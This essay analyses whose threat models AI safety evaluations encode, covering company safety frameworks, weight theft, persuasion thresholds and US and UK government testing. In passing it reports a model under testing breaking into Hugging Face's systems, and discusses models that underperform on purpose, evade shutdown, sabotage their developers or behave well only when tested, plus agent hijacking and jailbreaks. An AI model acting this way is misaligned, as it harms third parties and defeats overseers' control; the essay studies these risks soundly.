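# Whose Threat Model Do AI Safety Evaluations Encode?

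## What a threat model is and how a test depends on it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm or help someone else cause it. Testers may ask the model exam questions about viruses, set it to work in a practice computer network, or try to talk it out of a refusal. A company may then use the result to decide whether to release the model, or a ministry may use it to decide whether to adopt or ban the model. Before testing, the testers need to decide who or what needs protection, against which harm, and from whom, including the skill, resources and access of whoever might cause the harm. A threat model is a statement of those choices.

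The main evaluators are the companies that build the models and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the evaluation centre in the US Commerce Department. Each company works under its own safety framework, a published policy that ties test results to security measures and release decisions. Independent firms and institutes do much of the remaining evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for them on behalf of nine countries and the European Union (China is not a member).

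### The parts of a threat model

The adversary is the person, group, state, company or AI system that evaluators treat as the source of harm. Describing one takes more than a name. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Similarly, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, recommends that developers draw up "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile covers who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how far the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. One capability can call for two profiles, as a footnote points out, because a criminal gang and a nation state might both want a model that finds software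 flaws automatically but would use it differently.

Skill and resources tend to go together, and security researchers often grade them together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a scale that runs from OC1, an amateur's attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by an institution with serious cyber capability. The grade matters because the same model does not help every attacker equally. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other tools available. Murray and colleagues estimated uplift for nine kinds of cyberattack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the uplift for an intelligence service from the uplift measured for a novice.

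CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a RAND exercise from January 2024 in which participants planned biological attacks. Differences in their expertise affected the plans more than access to a language model did. Models were far weaker then, so the result is a poor guide to current uplift, but it is a good reason for researchers to report who played the attacker.

Access ranges from a chat window to the model's parameters, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the supplier keeps the parameters and customers send requests. An attacker using a closed service often needs a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, but someone with a downloaded copy can retrain the model to stop refusing.

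The stakeholder is the person or body that would bear the harm or must decide whether to use the model. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page so that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a mailbox or browser) serves the attacker instead of its user. *AgentDojo* is a public benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, with 27 such attacks. *Owner-Harm* (2026) treats the agent's owner as the stakeholder and reclassifies the attacks by what the owner would lose. It classifies eight of the nine banking attacks as financial harm and six of the seven travel attacks as breaches of privacy. All of these attacks would be of little use to a tester concerned with mass-casualty weapons.

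### From a decision to a test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a threat model into a test and illustrates the steps with one hypothetical case. In this case, a decision-maker must allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

The decision comes first because it sets the boundaries of the threat model. In this case, experts will study the results before the decision-maker acts, the horizon is one year, and only infrastructure within the jurisdiction counts. These limits already rule out some scenarios, such as an attack on a nuclear plant if the jurisdiction has none.

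In setting a threat model, a decision-maker could worry about any developer anywhere, or only about those who work at a power company or waterworks. Gekker and colleagues choose the insiders, and this greatly affects which capability they treat as critical, meaning the one that would help the adversary most. That could be a skill whose absence now holds attackers back, the hardest part of the attack, or whatever would let them attack at scale. An insider who writes software for a living can already program and knows the plant, so neither skill is worth testing. Nor is reconnaissance from outside, since the insider is already in. That leaves lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to more important ones within the network while still able to run malicious code. If the adversary were a foreign intelligence service instead, reconnaissance would matter again, and a service with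 its own hackers might gain nothing from a model that moves through a network no better than they do.

Evaluators can't test this on a working power grid, so they need a proxy task, a safe stand-in that should require the same skill. For the insider, a fair proxy might be a practice network where the model starts with an employee's account on one machine. For an outsider, the model would have to start with much less. Small details of the set-up can unintentionally change which adversary the test represents. For example, Gekker and colleagues mention tests that run without internet access for safety reasons, although real attackers usually have it. They also say that evaluators should count complete successes if they are worried about a model acting alone, but that the average score over sub-tasks is more useful if they are worried about a human using a model, because the human may be able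 to supply the step that the model got wrong.

The threshold is the score at which the capability counts as dangerous. In the running example, it is a 10% success rate at generating code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold at the design stage, to prevent arguments about it after the results are in. But how dangerous a 10% success rate is depends on how many attempts the adversary can make. An insider may get only one attempt before being detected, while a gang that could make twenty independent attempts unnoticed would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

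The last element is the action a developer takes when a model crosses a threshold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives two examples: withholding release and stopping further training until the developer has resolved the risk. Companies write their own versions into their safety frameworks. The choice of action also assumes a particular adversary. Withholding release stops a customer from misusing the model but doesn't stop a thief from copying the parameters from the company's servers.

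### The adversary in each kind of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with a harmful task, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The adversary is usually a person who would use the model as a tool. Testers may examine the model alone, or they may run an uplift study, in which some participants attempt the task with the model and others without it. (NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027.) Sometimes the adversary is the AI system itself. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent simulated dangerous tools, puts it under time pressure or limits its resources, and tests whether it takes a forbidden shortcut. The researchers assume that the agent has no malice, only a preference for completing the task.

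A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's refusals, filters and other protections stop misuse. Here the adversary must get past the defences before the model is useful to them, so persistence and inside knowledge matter more. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare the expertise, time and resources of the red team (the testers who play the attacker) with those of a relevant real attacker, and to make up for any shortfall by giving the red team extra access or an easier task. Without that correction, if three contractors fail to break a model's safeguards in a week, the result is evidence only that the safeguards can withstand an attacker with roughly those resources.

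Trust evaluations test whether users can rely on a model given its origin, and cover censorship, propaganda, hidden flaws and resistance to manipulation. The user is now the potential victim, and the suspect is the model's maker or the state behind the maker. By December 2026, CAISI had become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). Its remit includes checking "adversary" AI systems for "malign foreign influence" and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger can set off). Here "adversary" means a foreign rival, and the label is in place before any test begins. Tests of resistance to manipulation also consider a hijacker, who may have no connection with the maker.

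A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a model might be too weak to help a bioterrorist but repeat a government's line on every political question, so no newsroom should rely on it.

### A formula for the choice of adversary

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three things: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm. They first estimate the risk without AI and then what the AI adds. A simplified version makes the role of the adversary visible. For a model m and a stakeholder s, add up over every adversary a:

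Risk of m to s = Σₐ Wₛ(a) × E(m, a)

W, the weight a stakeholder gives to an adversary, is the likelihood of an attempt times the harm to that stakeholder if it succeeds. E is how much the model's availability or use adds to the adversary's chance of success. Testers may be able to measure E, but W depends on the stakeholder.

Suppose there are two AI models, M and N, and two adversaries, a criminal hacker and a supplier that might cut off access. All the figures here are invented. M is open-weight. It raises the hacker's chance of success by 0.10, but no supplier can take it away from a user who has a copy. N is closed and better guarded, so it raises the hacker's chance by only 0.04, but dependence on it raises the supplier's chance of success by 0.20.

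| | Criminal hacker | Supplier cutting off access | Risk from M | Risk from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E for open model M | 0.10 | 0 | | |
| E for closed model N | 0.04 | 0.20 | | |
| Weights of first stakeholder | 100 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Weights of second stakeholder | 20 | 60 | 2 | 12.8 |

For the first stakeholder, N carries a risk of 100 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.20 = 6 and M a risk of 10, so N is safer. For the second stakeholder, the same test results give N a risk of 12.8 and M a risk of 2, so M is safer. M is the riskier model whenever the hacker's weight is more than 3⅓ times the supplier's. Neither stakeholder is mistaken about the models. Analysts can reweight published scores in the same way.

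The phrase "available or in use" covers two different conditions. The hacker gains once a model is on the market, regardless of who else adopts it, but a supplier can cut off only those who depend on it. If both models are already on the market, a ministry choosing between them cannot change the hacker's part of the sum, so only the supplier's part should guide the purchase. A regulator deciding whether to permit release has to consider the whole sum. Here too, the evaluator has to identify the decision first.

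The formula also puts all the harm in one unit, which is fairly easy for cybercrime, where Murray and colleagues use dollars, but much harder when one adversary threatens lives and another threatens free speech. It counts only the model's effect on the chance of success, so a model that let a gang attack ten times as many victims at the old success rate would have an E of zero despite the added harm. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated the effect of AI on the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, no single factor dominated. Their nine human experts disagreed much more about uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about uplift in probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it still suggests that W will be harder to agree on than E.

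### The case for declaring assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue with regulation in mind that evaluators should have to publish the choices they make before a test, because so much depends on them. They observe that when evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks, developers conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. This reasoning works only if the evaluators have thought of every route to harm that the adversary could find. The proxy must also be necessary for the real task, so that a model that fails the proxy cannot succeed another way. Finally, the evaluators must have brought out everything the model can do, because clumsy prompting or a model that underperforms on purpose will produce a reassuring score.

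These assumptions are easier to justify for some adversaries than for others. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify them with enough expert help, though well-resourced states make this harder. Evaluators have an advantage over the public because they can test and fine-tune a version without safety training, while outsiders get only a monitored service. An open-weight release removes most of that advantage. For an AI system acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone yet knows how to justify the assumptions. The system might find a route to harm that no human has considered, or exploit one in a way that doesn't require skill at the proxy task. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does, and early enough for someone to stop development.

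Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions with reasons, that outside experts review them, and that high-risk development stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. One can support publication without supporting the halt. Gekker and colleagues grant that a complete list of threat models is often out of reach and recommend revising it as work proceeds, whereas under a strict reading of Barnett and Thiergart's rule, an incomplete list could be grounds for a halt. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions currently lack a good justification, so their rule would require halts immediately. Whether that counts against the rule depends on how one weighs a possible catastrophe against the benefits of going ahead. Publishing a detailed threat model may also give attackers useful information, and Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for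 such details.

The milder demand has since become ordinary advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to include this in their reports. However, a developer that complied fully with Barnett and Thiergart's list would still leave half of the formula undeclared. The listed assumptions concern whether evaluators have found the threats and measured the model properly, which bears on E. The list omits whose losses count and how much they count relative to other people's, so a developer could justify every item while protecting only the people it had in mind from the start.

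## The companies' view: outsiders who misuse or steal a model

AI companies set out their threat models in their safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a framework when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

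Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all revise their frameworks, so the version matters. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July, as current. Google DeepMind's latest is version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026. OpenAI's latest is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting.

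### The adversary behind each threshold

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and the adversary is a person or small group with something like an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Here Anthropic has in mind a programme that has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities, and lacks only a world-leading specialist, of whom there are hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold about help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current policy has no separate threshold for states, although a state could run the programme just described.

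In the third threshold the adversary is the AI system itself. Anthropic worries about a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets and that can act with some subterfuge. At present this is most likely to arise inside an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The last threshold, the automation of research, involves every adversary: users backed by leading states, thieves, malicious employees and the model. Anthropic would consider it crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

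OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also requires them during development. For biological and chemical weapons, the adversary at High is a novice, and the feared event is terrorism by non-state groups. At Critical, the adversary is an expert, or a model that is connected to laboratory equipment and needs no human. The cyber thresholds describe the target more fully than the attacker. High involves attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", whether a criminal gang or a government launches them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to comply with the law, is more specific about the attacker at this level and refers to uplift for small organisations.

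Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". In version 3.0, from September 2025, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned attackers with low to medium resources. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

| Company and threshold | Adversary | Threshold wording |
|---|---|---|
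| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic training | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-funded team that lacks a top specialist | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI | The model | "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" |
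| Anthropic: automated research | State-backed users and thieves, insiders, the model | "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Novice | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | Expert, or the model with laboratory equipment | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
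| OpenAI: cyber, High | Any attacker who wants to work at scale | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Anyone with a goal, or the model | "given only a high level desired goal" |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | None named | "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model, if humans lose control | "capable of recursively self improving" |
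| Google DeepMind: weapons (version 3.0) | Attackers with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds severe expected harm (paraphrase) |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation (version 3.0) | A manipulative user, or the model | Changing beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes settings (paraphrase) |

The thresholds for weapons also depend on what the adversary could do without the model. OpenAI compares its novice with one who has unlimited access to 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date can make the measured uplift much larger. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with 2021 tools, a 9% chance with a rival's model already on sale, and a 10% chance with the new model. The new model's uplift is nine percentage points against the 2021 baseline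 and one point against the current market. If the baseline moved with the market, every company could say that its model added almost nothing, even though the novice's chances had risen tenfold since 2021.

### Which thieves the companies promise to stop

A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, escapes the company's refusals, filters and monitoring. The companies' promises about theft draw on a scale that RAND, a US research institute, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks. It matched each class with a security level. A developer at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

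Each class of attacker has far more resources than the one below it. OC2 is roughly one capable hacker with a few weeks and $10,000. OC3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, for which RAND assumed about ten professionals, several months and $1 million. OC4 is a routine operation by a leading state service, with about a hundred people, a year and $10 million. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, for which RAND assumed a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. A company at SL4 is therefore defended against routine operations by foreign intelligence services, but has no assurance against a service that has made the company's model a national priority.

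Anthropic names SL4 as the likely requirement for its thresholds on novel weapons and automated research. But for automated research, it also wants developers to argue that theft would not help even users backed by "top-tier states". SL4 would not support that argument if such a state mounted an OC5 operation. Anthropic partly deals with this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, so the required level could rise above SL4. Countries and companies within the regime would not need to guard against theft by each other. Whether SL4 is enough therefore depends partly on whether the states with the best hackers have joined.

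These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Under its own, more modest plan, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard for both weapons thresholds. At the top threshold, it also promises ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to achieve that security.

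In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or compromised by a state from the attackers ASL-3 should stop (Anthropic 2026, version history). Previously, it had excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic reasoned that its weapons scenario requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. In its scenario for automated research, the danger came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from inside, which involves no theft.

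The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks because a single thief could publish the parameters and give everyone an unguarded copy. Suppose fifty employees could steal the parameters, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 5% a year. Anthropic may have good reasons to think the true figure is far lower, but the small number of potential thieves is not a good reason to think so.

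OpenAI's thresholds call for security controls that meet a "High standard" but don't specify which kinds of thief the controls should stop. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security at about RAND's SL2 for its weapons level, which would not cover theft by criminal syndicates. The April 2026 version has a stricter "Security Level 2+", which the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts among that version's main improvements.

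### Disagreement over persuasion

The companies agree that biological weapons belong in a safety framework but disagree about persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm.

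OpenAI has five criteria for a tracked category. There must be a plausible path to the harm, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, or not at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda fits the last criterion badly because it usually works slowly and other people can rebut it. It fits the "net new" criterion better. Propaganda itself is not new, but if one person could run a campaign that used to require a government department, the attacker and the cost would both be new.

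The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced by OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's own model o3, asked to assess the company's argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

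OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in its paperwork again because of the law. Its governance framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, and gives election interference as an example. The framework has three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, since whether a persuasive essay is harmful depends on who sends it to whom, and a company can observe a coordinated campaign only once it has started. But a company can monitor only the customers of its own service, so monitoring cannot find a campaign run on a stolen copy of the model.

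Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level in September 2025 for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes settings, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported. Anthropic has no threshold for political persuasion. Its policy covers manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its users, and the company leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

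The companies split differently on cyberattacks. OpenAI has tracked them from the start, and it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical cyber threshold. Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold. This doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores hacking, but the thresholds that the two companies' models have crossed aren't directly comparable, because they cover different risks.

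The size of harm that counts can vary even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's governance framework, which follows legal definitions, includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the governance framework's financial threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

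### The developer and its customers as adversaries

Anthropic's policy makes one exception to the focus on outsiders. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". It suggests an internal usage policy with compartments, controls and monitoring that even the most privileged technical staff could not get around, partly because insiders use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic also says developers should be able to argue that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into a model.

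This too is an industry-wide recommendation. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". This would make misconduct easier to detect, but it is weaker than a promise to restrict what the chief executive can do. Under the same policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

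The two of them face some checks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors, see each risk report after its approval. They must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. Staff can report violations anonymously. These arrangements could restrain a reckless executive, but they could work against one who was deliberately misusing a model only if somebody else found out.

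No threshold in OpenAI's framework treats the company's own leaders as the adversary. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The analysis of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly criticises its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgement.

Government customers are harder to classify. Anthropic's top threshold applies to any user, including one backed by a leading state, so it could cover a government that bought access and used it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also cites sudden shifts in the global balance of power as a reason to worry about automated research. But no threshold covers a government that uses a model to watch or silence its own citizens, which is part of the wider problem of concentrated power. The companies also treat governments as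 partners. OpenAI, for instance, plans to consult the US government if a model shows dangerous nuclear capabilities, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

### The case for the companies' choices

A company has limited time and expertise, and some mistakes are much worse than others. If a model helps start a pandemic, nobody can recall the pathogen, but a company that finds customers running a propaganda network can quickly close their accounts. Google DeepMind describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity, and OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar. Harms below the bar still fall under other policies. The focus on novices makes sense for the same reason. There are far more novices than expert weapon-makers, and they have been held back by not having knowledge that a model might supply. Uplift trials can test that assumption.

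Thresholds also need to be measurable because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to explain away one that no one can measure. OpenAI has a category for threats that are not yet ready for measurable thresholds, including models that underperform on purpose and models that copy themselves to evade shutdown. It promises to research these threats and can set full thresholds for them later.

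The drawback of requiring a threat to be measurable is that measurability depends partly on where companies have spent money. Biology has expert-written questions and laboratory trials because somebody paid for them. A threat with fewer tests will look vague, fail the requirement and so attract less investment in tests.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did and, as GovAI recounts, to pause if it could not. Anthropic now considers this a mistake when rivals keep going. Its main argument is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company has therefore made some promises conditional. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic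 risk is contained. If every competitor at the frontier can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise to delay applies to an ordinary race, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, though Anthropic says that it might pause anyway.

This argument is reasonable when applied to a novice who can choose among several equally capable models, because one company's refusal then changes little. It is much less persuasive when applied to insiders, because a developer has more control over its own executives, staff and contracts than over foreign hackers or competitors. If companies ranked threats by how much they could do about them, insiders would rank near the top.

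### How well published results support the companies' claims

A company that releases a model after testing it usually claims either that the model has not crossed a threshold or that it has but the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how the first claim can go wrong. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

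The adversary was the model itself, a danger OpenAI had foreseen. Its framework warns that a model good enough at hacking might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over every other risk. At the High cyber threshold, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, which might not cover a model still in testing. The weak point was that protection depended on estimated capability. If monitoring starts only once evaluators rate a model as dangerous, a dangerous model that they underestimate goes unmonitored.

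OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its model Sol. The monitoring system examines every token, or fragment of text, that the model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

In the same weeks, OpenAI was assessing Astra. It first announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability and then, on 1 September, that Astra had reached it. Treating the threshold as crossed when in doubt is cautious and counts in OpenAI's favour. The safeguards are harder to assess. In April 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. That left it to write the standard when the first such model arrived, with a product nearly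 finished. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made the related complaint that version 2's sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure the company must be that they work, which leaves little for an outsider to hold it to.

Anthropic has been frank about the limits of its tests. In 2024 it disclosed that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be low. In February 2026 it concluded, largely from the opinions of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

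A company's evidence can also concern a weaker attacker than the one it has in mind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, a goal it set partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounty, which pays members of the public to find jailbreaks, by testing both on its biological weapons filters. The system outperformed hundreds of bounty hunters, and Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. But the comparison included no state-sponsored team, which could work for longer and keep its best discoveries secret.

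Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes the most elaborate argument about the model as adversary. Its case about sabotage rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment of the current ones. Each alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim if they would not all fail at once, but a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could undermine several of them. Anthropic lists among the limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Another claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, the assumption Barnett and Thiergart found hardest to justify for AI systems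 acting on their own. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

Outside reviewers could help with all of this, and their access is improving. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work on site to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and publish their disagreements. For other risk reports Anthropic only aspires to external review, so it can publish its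 judgement that a model falls short of the threshold without an outsider checking the full evidence.

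## The US and UK governments' view: rival states and hostile users

The companies' frameworks deal mainly with outsiders who would misuse or steal a model. Governments fear those outsiders too, but some also fear the model's maker. A ministry about to install another country's model has good reason to ask whether it serves a foreign power, which the developer has little reason to ask about its own product. Since 2025 the US government has made checking for this risk part of the job of CAISI, its evaluation centre. The British government has concentrated on hostile users, regardless of who made the model.

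### The case for testing against a state's adversaries

A government must protect its own networks and secrets, and it is responsible for citizens who may never learn which model handled their bank records. Its opponents include intelligence services that can work on one target for years. A government would be negligent if it tested only for the novices and criminals described in the companies' thresholds.

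The law a developer works under also matters. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI policy, recounts the reasoning in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and antivirus software has privileged access to its users' machines, so the department found the risk unacceptable however well the product worked. An AI agent that reads a company's mail and edits its code has comparable access. Passing a test would provide little assurance, because the state could make the developer change the next version.

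A model's origin can also legitimately affect how a tester reads an ambiguous result. Suppose two testers find the same odd flaw in code a model writes, and such a flaw is five times as likely to appear if the model was sabotaged as if it was not. One tester sees no motive for sabotage and starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The other knows that the maker answers to a hostile state and starts with 1 in 20. The flaw should raise the first tester's estimate to about 0.5% and the second's to about 21%. These figures are invented, but both testers reason correctly from them. Their starting estimates come from intelligence and politics, not from testing the model, and a Chinese tester could reason the same way about an American model. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggested that the Chinese Communist Party may fear foreign models for similar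 reasons.

Secrecy can also improve a test. An intelligence agency knows which software flaws its rivals exploit and which targets they have probed, so it can build tasks that resemble a real operation more closely than a public benchmark does. Developers also cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA to run a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The three bodies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the head of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But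 outsiders cannot find out which adversary the tests represent or notice a mistake in them.

### What CAISI and UK AISI look for

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same announcement gave the centre the task of looking for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

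OpenAI's abandoned persuasion category concerned users who might spread propaganda with its model, whereas CAISI's new task was to find out whether a foreign developer had put propaganda into a model. These concerns can require quite different tests, since a model that is very bad at running an influence campaign might still deny a massacre when asked about it.

The White House made the task more specific in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which the archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). CAISI is to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish evaluations "as appropriate". It is also to help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. According to SCSP's *Winning the AI Race*, the government will also assess the risks of using adversary-developed AI in American infrastructure, including possible backdoors.

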